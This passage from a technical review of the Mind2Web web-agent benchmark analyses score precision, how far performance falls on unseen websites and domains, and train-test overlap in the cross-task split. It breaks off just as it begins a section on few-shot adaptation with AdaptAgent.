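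Both calculations assume that the tasks are independent, but the cross-website tasks come from only 10 websites. An agent that can't work one site's date picker will probably fail every task that needs it, so the second failure on that site tells us less than the first. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1)

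Here *m* is the average number of tasks per website and ρ is the correlation between results on the same website. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative. With 17.7 tasks per site and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.67, so the 177 tasks are about as informative as 66 independent tasks.

| Assumed correlation within a site | Effective number of tasks | Standard error of a 5.1% score |
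|---|---|---|
| 0 | 177 | 1.7 points |
| 0.05 | 96 | 2.2 points |
| 0.1 | 66 | 2.7 points |
| 0.2 | 41 | 3.4 points |

At a correlation of 0.1, the Wilson interval widens to between 1.8% and 13.2%, but the true correlation could be lower or higher. In three real evaluations that Miller examined, correcting for groups of related questions multiplied the standard error by 1.1 to 3. Estimating the correlation from Mind2Web's own results would not resolve this uncertainty, because such estimates need about 50 groups, according to a rule of thumb cited in *GYROval*.

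Deng and colleagues ran Flan-T5-XL five times on the cross-website set, shuffling the multiple-choice options each time, and got a step success rate of 39.5% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The tasks and websites were the same in every run, so the standard deviation doesn't measure how much the score would change with other websites.

The 50-task samples drawn for GPT-4 give a better indication of how precise the scores are. Flan-T5-L's step success rate was 27.6% on the cross-domain sample and 37.3% on the full set. On the sample, it scored slightly below the smallest Flan-T5 model, which it had beaten by almost 6 points on the full set.

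Step success rates are more precise than task success rates relative to their size. If an agent's step success rate varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the correlation within a site is again 0.1, the standard error is about 3.1 points on the cross-website set and 1.3 on the cross-domain set. Flan-T5-XL's scores on these two sets differ by 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −6 to +7, so the real difference could be several points. On the same assumptions, its 13-point drop from the cross-task set to the cross-website set is far too large to be due to chance.

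Miller recommends comparing two models task by task on the same test set, which removes much of the noise because tasks that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other. This makes it easier to tell which of two agents handles new websites better, but it can't make a comparison of one agent across two test sets more precise, because the tasks are different.

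## How far does performance fall on unseen websites and domains?

In Mind2Web's original 2023 experiments, the best model lost about a quarter of its step success rate on websites outside its training data. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Flan-T5 on the training set, with these step success rates:

| Model | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-B (smallest) | 41.0% | 29.5% | 31.6% |
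| Flan-T5-L | 50.3% | 35.3% | 37.3% |
| Flan-T5-XL (largest) | 52.0% | 38.9% | 39.6% |

Larger models did better on every set, but the gap between familiar and new websites remained. The largest model's step success was higher than the smallest's by 11.0 points on the cross-task set, 9.4 on the cross-website set and 8.0 on the cross-domain set, so the extra size helped slightly more on familiar websites than on new ones.

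The scores on the last two sets are nearly equal, although only the cross-domain set has unfamiliar subjects. Deng and colleagues averaged five runs of the largest model and got 39.5% and 39.6%. They therefore attribute the difficulty more to website design than to subject matter. They also plotted step success for each website and saw no clear distinction between the two sets. If they are right, a developer could prepare an agent for government forms by training it on enough different shops and travel sites.

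### Other explanations for the near-tie

A familiar domain may have helped little because the models had seen too few tasks in it to learn much. Zheng and colleagues count 17 secondary domains among the 73 training websites, an average of about four sites and 60 tasks per domain. A model tested on an unseen airline site would therefore have trained on only a few dozen tasks from a few other airlines' sites.

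The cross-domain set's shorter tasks and simpler pages may also hide a real drop in performance caused by moving to a new subject. The subjects may differ in difficulty too. *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, an open language model with no fine-tuning on Mind2Web, did best on Shopping and worst on Travel. Travel is one of the three domains in the cross-website set and is absent from the cross-domain set.

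The cross-website score also depends on which 10 sites were chosen, because each supplies about a tenth of the set's tasks. Replacing one site with another on which the model's step success is 30 points higher would raise the overall score by 3 points, whereas the two sets differ by only 0.7 points for Flan-T5-XL. A plot of individual sites would show a large difference between the sets, but it could easily miss one of a few points.

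Chance could also hide a difference of several points, since the rough interval for Flan-T5-XL runs from −6 to +7. Many later models show the same near-tie, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because researchers tested them all on the same 10 websites. If those sites are unusually hard, they are likely to be hard for every model.

### Scores without training on Mind2Web

One way to measure the sets' difficulty is to test models that never trained on Mind2Web's training set. All three sets are equally new to these models, because the cross-task websites are "seen" only by a model that trained on other tasks from those sites. Differences between an untuned model's scores on the three sets must therefore come mostly from the tasks, the pages and the scoring.

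The next table gives step success for seven untuned systems. Deng and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using only 50 tasks per set for GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4V with SeeAct, their method in which the model describes its next action and then chooses a matching element from a list. Verma and colleagues used SeeAct with the newer GPT-4o and also tested CogAgent, an open model trained to read screenshots of interfaces. Verma and colleagues redrew the cross-task set to reduce its overlap with the training set. The results for a Claude model and for GPT-4V with OmniParser, a program that finds the elements in a screenshot, come from a comparison in *Mano Technical Report* by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025).

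| System | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 16.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4 | 36.2% | 30.1% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4V with SeeAct | 40.2% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4V with OmniParser | 39.4% | 36.5% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o with SeeAct | 56.3% | 49.9% | 53.7% |
| Claude | 53.5% | 47.7% | 56.4% |
| CogAgent | 25.1% | 21.3% | 23.3% |

All seven models did worse on the cross-website set than on the cross-task set, by 4.9 points on average. All except GPT-4 also did worse on it than on the cross-domain set, and the average difference across all seven is 3.3 points. The 10 sites in the cross-website set therefore seem to be harder than the rest, even for a model that has seen none of the sites before.

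In the 2023 result, Flan-T5-XL fell by 13.1 points from the cross-task to the cross-website set and by 12.4 points from the cross-task to the cross-domain set. The untuned systems fell by an average of 4.9 and 1.6 points. Subtracting these drops to adjust for task difficulty leaves about 8 points for an unfamiliar website and 11 for an unfamiliar domain. On this estimate, an unfamiliar domain adds some difficulty beyond that of an unfamiliar website, but this doesn't show in the raw drops because the cross-domain tasks are easier.

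The estimate is rough. The untuned systems' change from the cross-task to the cross-domain set ranges from a gain of 2.9 points to a loss of 9.8. Some of these systems also used Mind2Web's candidate filter, which works slightly better on the websites it was trained on. The filter can't fully explain the losses, since GPT-4V with OmniParser takes its elements from the screenshot and still lost 2.9 points on the cross-website set. The developers of proprietary models also don't publish their training data, so some of these models may have been trained on Mind2Web.

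Task success can rank the test sets differently from step success. In Verma and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o got the most individual steps right on the cross-task set, but it completed 14.4% of tasks there, compared with 15.8% on the cross-website set and 19.5% on the cross-domain set. The likely reason is task length, which averages 7.6 actions in the multimodal cross-task set and 5.9 in the cross-domain set. If steps were independent and every task had the average length, GPT-4o's step success rates would give task success of 1.3% on the cross-task set and 2.6% on the cross-domain set. The real figures are much higher, but the calculation shows how shorter tasks can reverse the order. It doesn't explain why task success was 1.5 points higher on the cross-website set than on the cross-task set, but that difference amounts to only about two tasks.

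### How much each set gains from training

Testing the same model before and after it trains on Mind2Web separates difficulty from familiarity more directly. If a hard test set lowers both scores by the same amount, the difference between them reflects only the gain from training. That gain should be largest where the test set most resembles the training data.

The results below cover three models. Deng and colleagues report element accuracy for Flan-T5-XL with and without fine-tuning, and Verma and colleagues report both measures for CogAgent. *GUICrafter* (2026) compares two versions of GUI-R1-7B, a model that learns to operate interfaces by trying actions and receiving rewards for good ones (reinforcement learning). One version trained on about 3,000 samples, including about 100 from Mind2Web, so it is not quite untuned. The other trained on Mind2Web's full training set. The gains in brackets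 are in percentage points and are calculated from the unrounded scores.

| Model and measure | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL, element accuracy | 10.8 → 55.1 (+44.3) | 7.8 → 42.0 (+34.2) | 11.7 → 42.1 (+30.4) |
| GUI-R1-7B, step success | 33.8 → 66.8 (+33.0) | 35.0 → 60.0 (+25.0) | 35.7 → 59.0 (+23.3) |
| CogAgent, step success | 25.1 → 54.4 (+29.3) | 21.3 → 47.1 (+25.9) | 23.3 → 55.7 (+32.4) |
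| CogAgent, element accuracy | 30.6 → 59.5 (+28.8) | 31.5 → 53.2 (+21.7) | 32.2 → 61.4 (+29.2) |

Training improved Flan-T5-XL and GUI-R1-7B most on familiar websites, less on new websites in familiar domains, and least in new domains. On new websites, Flan-T5-XL's element accuracy after training was almost the same in familiar and new domains, but it had started lower in familiar domains and so gained 3.8 points more there. GUI-R1-7B's gain on new websites was also larger in familiar domains, by 1.7 points. Both results suggest that training on a domain helps a little on new websites in that domain, which fits the estimate from the untuned systems.

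CogAgent's results contradict this. It gained most on the cross-domain set, by either measure, and least on the cross-website set. The redrawn cross-task set may explain its modest gain on familiar websites, since fewer of the test tasks resembled training tasks. But Verma and colleagues left the other two sets unchanged, so the redrawing can't explain why the cross-domain gain was larger than the cross-website gain. That difference probably isn't an accident of one training run either, because Zhao and colleagues list different scores for CogAgent that are also higher on the cross-domain set (59.4%) than on the cross-website set (54.0%).

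These disagreements don't come from the choice to subtract percentage points. Another approach is to ask what share of a model's errors training removed:

| Model and measure | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL, element accuracy | 50% | 37% | 34% |
| GUI-R1-7B, step success | 50% | 38% | 36% |
| CogAgent, step success | 39% | 33% | 42% |

The order for each model is the same as before. The first two models' results are surprisingly similar, given that one model reads page code and the other reads screenshots. This may be a coincidence, because the results use different measures.

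The sizes of the gains are weak evidence of which model learned more, because they use different metrics and come from different cross-task tests. Flan-T5-XL gained 44.3 points in element accuracy, while CogAgent gained 29.3 points in step success, which is harder to achieve.

Flan-T5-XL's scores before fine-tuning are also so low that they show little about how hard each test set is. Deng and colleagues write that the model fails at the task without fine-tuning, which they expected because its earlier training had not prepared it for HTML. Such a model will score low on easy and hard sets alike. Subtracting its starting scores therefore takes about 10 points off each fine-tuned score and leaves most of the original pattern, including any part that comes from difficulty.

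CogAgent and GUI-R1-7B scored higher before tuning, but those scores also depend on how well the prompt suits the model. Zheng and colleagues measured step success of 17.6%, 13.4% and 15.5% for untuned CogAgent, about 8 points below Verma and colleagues' figures for the same model.

Some of the gain also comes from learning Mind2Web's conventions. GUI-R1-7B's operation F1 on the cross-task set rose from 42.7 to 91.2 with full training. The model could probably already tell clicking from typing before this training, and its score was probably low because it expressed its actions in a way that didn't match the recordings. Learning the expected format raises scores on every set, including those with unseen websites, without making the model better at using a website.

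With that caution, most of the benefit of training carries over. Flan-T5-XL's gain on unseen websites was 77% of its gain on familiar ones, and GUI-R1-7B's was 76%. In unseen domains, the figures were 69% and 71%. With only 292 of the 1,009 training tasks, four from each website, CogAgent achieved between 86% and 89% of its full improvement, scoring 50.3%, 44.3% and 52.2% on the three test sets. Models may first learn what websites have in common, along with the conventions of the test, which would explain such rapid improvement on all three sets.

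### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

If fine-tuning helps most on familiar websites, its advantage over prompting a stronger general model should shrink on unfamiliar ones. Zheng and colleagues made this comparison on the multimodal version of the dataset. They fine-tuned both Flan-T5-XL and BLIP-2-T5-XL, a related model that also takes screenshots as input.

| Model | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain |
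|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 53.5% | 41.1% | 38.9% |
| BLIP-2-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 47.0% | 37.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4V with SeeAct, prompted | 40.2% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
| Flan-T5-XL's lead over GPT-4V | 13.3 points | 8.7 points | 2.1 points |

Flan-T5-XL's lead in step success almost disappears in new domains, where GPT-4V picked the right element slightly more often (42.4% of steps compared with 41.4%). Zheng and colleagues conclude that prompting large models generalises better to unseen websites, while fine-tuning remains competitive for a developer who needs an agent for one particular site. Their results support this if "generalises better" means that performance drops less on new sites. But Flan-T5-XL still had higher step success on all three sets, so the results don't show that GPT-4V was the better agent on new sites.

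GPT-4V did much better when people helped it with grounding. For 30 tasks from each set, Zheng and colleagues had someone read GPT-4V's description of its next action and pick the element it meant. The table compares this with GPT-4V choosing from the list by itself on the same tasks.

| Who matched the description to an element | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 39.1% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
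| A person | 61.9% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

When a person matched GPT-4V's planned actions to page elements, step success was about the same on all three sets. This suggests that GPT-4V planned about equally well on each, and that the cross-website pages mainly made it harder to find the right element. It supports Deng and colleagues' view that models can already work out roughly what to do but struggle to turn that into actions on a particular site. However, the sample is small, and a real agent must do the matching itself.

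### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The best newer models score much higher on all three sets, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar websites has roughly halved in percentage points. The table repeats the 2023 result for comparison. Zhao and colleagues report the scores for Mano-7B and UI-TARS-72B, which both work from screenshots. *GUICrafter* reports those for GUI-R1-7B, and *Why Generate a Click?* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the Qwen3-VL-8B result.

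| Model | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain | Fall to cross-website | Fall to cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL (2023) | 52.0% | 38.9% | 39.6% | 13.1 points | 12.4 points |
| UI-TARS-72B | 68.6% | 63.5% | 62.1% | 5.1 points | 6.5 points |
| Mano-7B | 73.9% | 68.3% | 67.6% | 5.6 points | 6.3 points |
| GUI-R1-7B, full Mind2Web training | 66.8% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 6.8 points | 7.8 points |
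| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 49.3% | 45.0% | 45.6% | 4.3 points | 3.7 points |

Mano-7B scores highest in the table on all three sets. The table includes none of the strongest proprietary models of 2026, so it doesn't show the best performance possible today.

The gap appears to have narrowed less when measured as the percentage increase in errors. Flan-T5-XL made 27% more errors on the cross-website set than on the cross-task set, and Mano-7B made 21% more. On the cross-domain set, the increases were 26% and 24%. Even this small improvement could come from the scoring, which marks some valid actions as wrong. If this lowered every model's score by 10 points on every set, both models would make about 35% more genuine errors on unseen websites than on familiar ones. Mano-7B makes far fewer errors than Flan-T5-XL on every set, but a new website may still increase its errors by about the same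 proportion.

Yet some of the remaining gap may be unrelated to familiarity. Mano-7B fell 5.6 points on the cross-website set, close to the average fall of 4.9 points for the untuned systems, which had no familiar websites. Its fall of 6.3 points on the cross-domain set is harder to explain without familiarity, because the untuned systems lost only 1.6 points there on average.

In Gan and colleagues' tests, choosing from menus was unusually hard on the 10 unseen websites in the cross-website set. A smaller version of their model, Qwen3-VL-4B, got only 14.8% of menu selections right there, compared with 32.2% on the cross-task set and 33.7% on the cross-domain set. The model had to work out which options belonged to which menu and then write out its choice. The researchers added small output layers that choose an element and one of its options directly, and used them whenever their confidence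 was high enough. Menu selection success on the unseen websites rose to 39.8%, although menu selections make up only 72 of the 973 steps in that set. Overall step success rose from 41.1% to 43.1% on the cross-website set and from 45.5% to 46.6% on the cross-task set. The training data was the same, so a small part of the original gap between the two sets probably came from how the model expressed its choices.

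Comparisons between papers are less reliable than comparisons between test sets within one paper. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bel*, measured an average step success of 47.8% over the three sets for GUI-R1-7B, while the figures in *GUICrafter* for the version with about 100 Mind2Web samples average 34.8%. If these are the same version, as seems likely, the test set-up alone accounts for the 13-point difference. Fan and colleagues also raised the 47.8% to 53.5% without training the model, by having it propose several actions, drawing each proposed click on the screenshot, and using another model to judge which action was most likely to be right.

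Gan and colleagues' task is also unusual because they show the model a part of the page chosen to include the correct element, with up to 64 candidates. Steps whose correct element can't be shown count as failures in the table above. Without those steps, the scores are 50.4%, 44.5% and 48.1%, and the fall on the cross-website set grows from 4.3 to 5.9 points.

Most of the newer models also trained on far more than Mind2Web's 73 websites. Gan and colleagues used about 213,000 steps from five datasets, with only 7,320 from Mind2Web. According to *GUICrafter*, UI-TARS trained on about 18.4 million samples. That much data may not be necessary, because *GUICrafter* describes its model as comparable to UI-TARS after training on 6,795 high-quality samples and 20,000 others that needed no human annotation.

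Mano-7B is a further-trained version of UI-TARS-1.5-7B. In the first stage of this further training, 10% of the data was open-source, 20% came from human annotators and 70% came from automatic exploration of websites. For the automatic exploration, a language model proposed web addresses, and a program explored each site up to 10 levels deep. Claude then judged the recordings of this exploration, and Zhao and colleagues kept the best ones. They later trained Mano-7B in live browsers.

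Zhao and colleagues don't list the websites they used. A language model asked for web addresses would probably suggest many popular ones, and Mind2Web also uses sites chosen for their popularity. Mano-7B may have been trained on some of the websites counted as unseen in its test results. If so, part of the narrowing of the gap since 2023 would reflect familiarity with those sites rather than better generalisation.

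## How much does the cross-task set overlap with the training set?

Researchers usually estimate how much an unfamiliar website lowers a model's performance by comparing its cross-website score with its cross-task score. This assumes that only the website changes. If many cross-task tasks nearly repeat training tasks, part of the drop comes from losing those repeats, and the comparison overstates the effect of the new website. Mind2Web contains such repeats, but nobody appears to have measured how much they raise scores.

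### Why repeats were likely

The cross-task set is a random draw, so a typical test task has about 14 training tasks from its own site (1,009 tasks over 73 sites). People use an airline's website for only a few kinds of task, such as finding a flight, checking in or looking up a flight's status. Fourteen training tasks can cover many of these, so a test task may differ from a training task only in its cities and dates.

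A random draw also tends to put tasks similar to the test tasks in the training set. If a test task had one near-duplicate on its site, the near-duplicate had about an 80% chance of going into the training set. If it had two, the chance that at least one went there was about 96%.

Deng and colleagues screened out similar task proposals but still expected some repetition. They write that in the cross-task setting the model "has likely encountered similar tasks".

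Test and training tasks from the same site also share pages, including the home page, where every demonstration starts. *GUI-JEPA* (2026) compared compact fingerprints of screenshots in AndroidControl, the dataset of Android tasks, and found that 35.0% of test screens closely matched a screen from 4,000 training recordings, although some matches were only generic layouts. A cross-task test is meant to test new goals on familiar sites, so shared pages are expected but repeated goals are a problem.

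### Two pairs of similar tasks

In an appendix to *AdaptAgent*, Verma and colleagues report "substantial overlap" between the two sets and warn that it could inflate scores. They give two examples:

| Training task | Cross-task test task |
|---|---|
| "add Prometheus movie to watchlist" | "add The Wire to the watchlist" |
| "find a cheapest flight from London to New York on 9th May" | "find cheapest flight from New York to Toronto, Canada on 29 April" |

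They found these pairs with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of different words that two texts share, divided by the number of different words in both together. If *A* and *B* are the two sets of words,

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The result is 0 if the texts have no words in common and 1 if they use exactly the same words. Repetition and word order make no difference.

The watchlist tasks have five distinct words each. They share three (add, to, watchlist) and use seven in total, so their similarity is 3/7, or about 0.43. The flight tasks have 12 distinct words each. They share eight and use 16 in total, so their similarity is 8/16, or 0.5.

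Verma and colleagues don't report how many test tasks have a training task this similar, so "substantial" is unquantified. They also don't name the websites in these examples. If the two flight tasks are from different travel sites, the overlap is milder, because the agent practised the goal on different pages from the ones it is tested on.

### How Verma and colleagues redrew the split

They then made a new training set and a new cross-task set:

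1. They pooled all the tasks from the existing two sets. By their count, this was 1,009 training tasks and 174 test tasks.
2. They calculated the Jaccard similarity of every pair of tasks on the same website.
3. For each task, they took its highest similarity to any other task on that site.
4. From each site, they moved the *K* tasks with the lowest values into the new test set and left the rest for training.
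5. They chose *K* so that both sets kept their original sizes. It must have varied between sites, because 174 tasks don't divide evenly among the sites.

Suppose an airline's site has these four invented tasks:

| Task | Highest similarity to another task |
|---|---|
| Find the cheapest flight from Boston to Miami | 0.78 |
| Find the cheapest flight from Denver to Miami | 0.78 |
| Check the status of flight 204 | 0.17 |
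| Show baggage fees for a family of four | 0.08 |

If *K* is 1, the baggage task is the only test task, and if *K* is 2, the flight-status task is also used for testing. The two nearly identical tasks both stay in training, so the model is never tested on one after training on the other.

Verma and colleagues inspected the new sets and found that even the most similar tasks across them were now quite different. In one pair, the training task is "show me all the events at any six flags park in Texas" and the test task is "show me all the artists with smith in their name". The two tasks share five of their 17 distinct words, a similarity of about 0.29. The shared words (show, me, all, the, in) could appear in almost any request.

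### Problems with the new split

Jaccard similarity can miss tasks that are the same but worded differently. In an example from question-answering research, two trivia questions ask for the island where Saint Aidan lived, but one mentions Saint Cuthbert and the North Sea, while the other mentions a monastery and a folk-rock band. They share only six of 31 words, a similarity of 0.19, lower than for the Six Flags and Smith tasks. On a shopping site, "find a cheap kettle" and "sort electric water boilers by lowest price" might need almost the same clicks, but Verma and colleagues' method would treat them as unrelated and could put them in different sets.

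The method also picks test tasks that are least like anything else on their site, so the most common requests mostly stay in training. It probably favours long descriptions too. If one task has 6 different words and another has 18, they can share at most 6, so their similarity can't exceed 6/18, or 0.33. One test task that Verma and colleagues quote is to find Batman figures under a certain price, with a minimum customer rating and same-day delivery. Each extra condition lengthens the description and usually adds steps to the task.

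GPT-4o's high step success but low task success on the amended set is consistent with the set containing many long tasks. The 2025 conference version of *AdaptAgent*, by Verma and colleagues, grades tasks by the complexity of their action sequences. With labels added to the screenshots, GPT-4o completed 56.7% of easy tasks, 13.7% of medium ones and no hard ones on the amended set, compared with 57.5%, 14.1% and 0.6% on the cross-website set. Within each grade, the amended tasks were about as hard for GPT-4o as the cross-website tasks. But the original cross-task set also had longer tasks than the other sets, so these results don't show that the amendment made the tasks longer.

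Moving tasks between the sets may also have put tasks with broken screenshots into the amended test set. Most of the amended test tasks probably come from the original training set, whose screenshots nobody checked. The share would be about 85% if word overlap is unrelated to which set a task was originally in, since 1,009 of the 1,183 pooled tasks were training tasks. Verma and colleagues don't mention checking the screenshots after the move.

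The new training set is also more repetitive, because near-identical tasks now stay together in it. This repetition could lower a model's scores on all three test sets.

Scores on the amended set aren't comparable with published cross-task scores, because most of the test tasks are different. Researchers would also have to retrain models fine-tuned on Mind2Web's standard training set before testing them on the amended set, because the standard training set contains most of the new test tasks.

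### Other ways to find repeated tasks

One alternative is to replace the details of each task with labels before comparing the wording. *FocusMem* (2026), which trains web agents to use records of earlier tasks, blanks out such details and removes any training record whose instruction then matches a test task's. Requiring an exact match would miss both of Verma and colleagues' original examples, because of small differences in wording such as "movie" and "a". Combining labels with Jaccard similarity works better on these examples. In the table below, labels replace titles, people, places, products, dates and numbers.

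| Pair | Similarity of the original wording | Similarity with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two watchlist tasks | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Two cheapest-flight tasks | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Six Flags events and artists named Smith | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| T-shirt and Batman figures, both under 10 dollars | 0.21 | 0.32 |

The first two pairs come from the original split and the last two from the amended one. Labels widen the gap between the two groups, because the original pairs differ mainly in their details. But four pairs are too few to set a threshold, and labels don't help with paraphrases.

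Researchers must also decide how much detail to remove before counting two tasks as the same. The same choice arises in text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query. Earlier splits hid only the values in a query. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) also hides the column names, so that queries with the same structure count as the same template. On websites, that would be like treating "add a film to the watchlist" and "add a shirt to the cart" as one task. An agent that has learned the first may still not know where to find the cart, so hiding this much detail is probably too strict for web tasks.

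VisualWebArena uses 233 templates to produce 910 tasks on three simulated websites. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) splits these tasks by template within each website, so the agent is tested on familiar sites but new templates. Mind2Web's workers wrote their tasks freely, so someone would have to sort them into templates before splitting them the same way.

Mind2Web could also be split by the recorded actions. Two tasks that use the same fields and buttons in the same order are nearly the same task, even if their descriptions are worded differently. This split would catch paraphrases but miss some repeats where two workers took different routes to the same goal.

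### How much overlap changed scores elsewhere

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, measured overlap in three datasets of factual questions, all with random splits and no exact duplicates. They used human annotators because they judged that automatic methods would find false matches and miss real ones. For each of 1,000 test questions per dataset, the annotators looked at up to 50 training questions with similar answers and marked any with the same meaning. They found a match for 32.5% of the test questions in Natural Questions, 33.6% in TriviaQA and 27.5% in WebQuestions. In a sample of 100 matches, 81 differed by only a word or two.

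The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions. Fusion-in-Decoder looks up Wikipedia passages before it answers, while BART answers from memory. The third system finds the most similar training question and returns its answer.

| System | All questions | Repeated questions | New questions with answers seen in training | New questions with new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
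| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

If repeated questions make up 32.5% of the whole test set, removing them would lower Fusion-in-Decoder's score from 51.4% to about 42% and BART's from 26.5% to about 7%. BART's overall score is about half of Fusion-in-Decoder's, but without the repeated questions it would be about a sixth. Some of the difference may come from the questions themselves, because Lewis and colleagues expected common answers, such as countries and public figures, to be rarer among questions with new answers.

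Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) studied a closer parallel to web tasks in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*. In the usual text-to-SQL split, which they call a question split, each question belongs to only one set, but the query that answers it can appear in both, perhaps with a different city or name. They proposed a query split, which replaces such details with variables and then puts all questions with the same query in the same set.

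To show what it takes to score well on the question split, they built a system that picks a query template from the training data and fills in the details from the question, so it can't produce a query that fits none of those templates. They compared it with several neural models, including one that writes the query word by word and can copy words from the question.

| Dataset | Questions per distinct query | Template system, question split → query split | Copying model, question split → query split |
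|---|---|---|---|
| Advising (university courses) | 21.7 | 80% → 0% | 70% → 0% |
| ATIS (flight booking) | 5.6 | 46% → 0% | 51% → 32% |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 3.6 | 57% → 0% | 71% → 20% |
| Academic (publications) | 1.1 | 0% → 0% | 81% → 74% |

The copying model's score fell by 70 points on Advising, where many questions have the same query, but by only 7 on Academic, where few do. The split also changed which model scored higher on GeoQuery. The copying model scored 71% on the question split, against 66% for a model from an earlier paper, but only 20% on the query split, against the other model's 40%.

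These results show that overlap can matter a great deal, but the numbers don't apply to Mind2Web. A question-answering system can repeat a memorised answer word for word, while a web agent still has to enter the new city and date and find the right elements on pages that may have changed since the training recording. However, the order of clicks is often the same as in training, and the text to type is usually in the task description.

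### The effect in Mind2Web is unknown

The increase in a score due to overlap depends on two things:

inflation = *s* × (*R* − *N*)

Test tasks that nearly repeat a training task would inflate a model's cross-task score by *s*(*R* − *N*), where *s* is the share of such tasks, *R* is the model's score on them, and *N* is the score it would get if they were new. For example, if 30% of cross-task tasks were repeats and a model scored 20 points higher on them for that reason, its overall score would be 6 points too high, which is almost half of Flan-T5-XL's 13-point drop on the cross-website set. The 30% and the 20 points are invented, and nobody seems to have measured either quantity for Mind2Web.

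The simplest way to check for inflated scores would be to train one model separately for the original and amended sets, then compare its scores on each. Verma and colleagues report results only for the amended set, and no other published work appears to make the comparison. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because the amended tasks may be harder for reasons unrelated to overlap.

The gains from training on Mind2Web are only weak evidence about the overlap. CogAgent, which Verma and colleagues tested on the amended set, had a smaller extra gain in step success on familiar sites than GUI-R1-7B (3.5 points compared with 8). But its extra gain in element accuracy was 7 points, not far below Flan-T5-XL's 10.

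*Synapse* offers evidence that similar tasks may not help much. Zheng and colleagues first gave GPT-3.5 the same few training examples for every test task, then used the examples they could find that were most similar to each task. This change should help most if a near-repeat reveals much of the answer. The table shows the change in step success for GPT-3.5 and for CodeLlama-7B, an open model.

| Model | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain |
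|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +1.4 points | +1.5 points | +0.2 points |
| CodeLlama-7B | +1.9 points | +1.0 points | −0.2 points |

GPT-3.5 gained no more on familiar sites than on unseen ones. But at each step the models received only a handful of page elements, and the right one was among them just 53% of the time, so even a perfect example often couldn't have helped. Repeats may also help more in fine-tuning than in a prompt. These results make a very large effect less likely, but they can't rule out an effect of several points.

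A better test would keep the original split and mark which test tasks have a near-repeat in training, as Lewis and colleagues did for questions. Researchers could then score existing models on both groups without training new ones. They should include an untuned model, because repeated tasks may be easier even without training on them, since common requests are often simple. If a fine-tuned model scored 25 points higher on repeated tasks than on the others, and an untuned model scored 10 points higher, overlap could plausibly explain the remaining 15 points. The result would be imprecise because the original set has only 252 tasks and the multimodal one has 177.

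### Is the overlap a fault?

People often repeat tasks on websites they know. Someone who flies to the same city every month wants an agent that can book the flight again with new dates, and doesn't care whether the agent works out the steps or remembers them. A test that removed every familiar task would underestimate how useful the agent is to that person. Similar tasks may even be an advantage for *LifeMem* (2026), which studies how agents reuse experience and takes its Mind2Web tasks from the cross-task set.

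*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), which audits 128 datasets, argues that whether a split is sound depends on what researchers want to learn from it. If they want to test whether a system can recognise something in people it wasn't trained on, nobody should appear in both the training and test sets. If they want to test whether it can identify people in its training data, the test set must contain new recordings of those people. Similarly, Finegan-Dollak and colleagues consider the question split fair for text-to-SQL if the dataset covers everything users might want to ask, because the system then only has to cope with different wording.

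Mind2Web has about 14 training tasks per site, which can't cover everything people do on a large shopping or travel site. Because the tasks were screened for similarity, they also probably repeat less often than real users' requests. The cross-task score may therefore underestimate how well an agent would handle users' routine requests and overestimate how well it would handle a new goal on the same site.

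The overlap is a more serious problem when researchers use the cross-task score as the baseline for unseen websites. That comparison needs tasks whose goals are about equally new in both sets, but a cross-task example may resemble a training task recorded on the same website, while a cross-website example can resemble only training tasks from other sites. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues recommend reporting results on both kinds of split. For web agents, separate scores for routine tasks and new goals would distinguish the benefit of having done a task before from that of knowing the website.

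## Can a few demonstrations adapt an agent to a new website?

Verma and colleagues tested how much one or two human demonstrations help an agent on a website it was not trained on. Their framework, AdaptAgent, adds the demonstrations to the prompt of a closed model such as GPT-4o, and uses them to further train an open model such as CogAgent.

### A demonstration in the prompt

GPT-4o receives the usual prompt from the SeeAct prompting method, plus a recording of a person doing one task. For each step of that task, the recording includes a screenshot, the main page elements, the element the person chose and what the person did with it. This is in-context learning, because the model's weights stay the same.

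In the cross-website test, each site's demonstration was one of its own test tasks, chosen at random. The cross-domain test used only one task from each of the two new domains as a demonstration. Those domains contained 53 websites with about 13 tasks each, so only about 24 of the 692 remaining tasks were on a site that the agent had seen demonstrated.

### Training a model to adapt quickly

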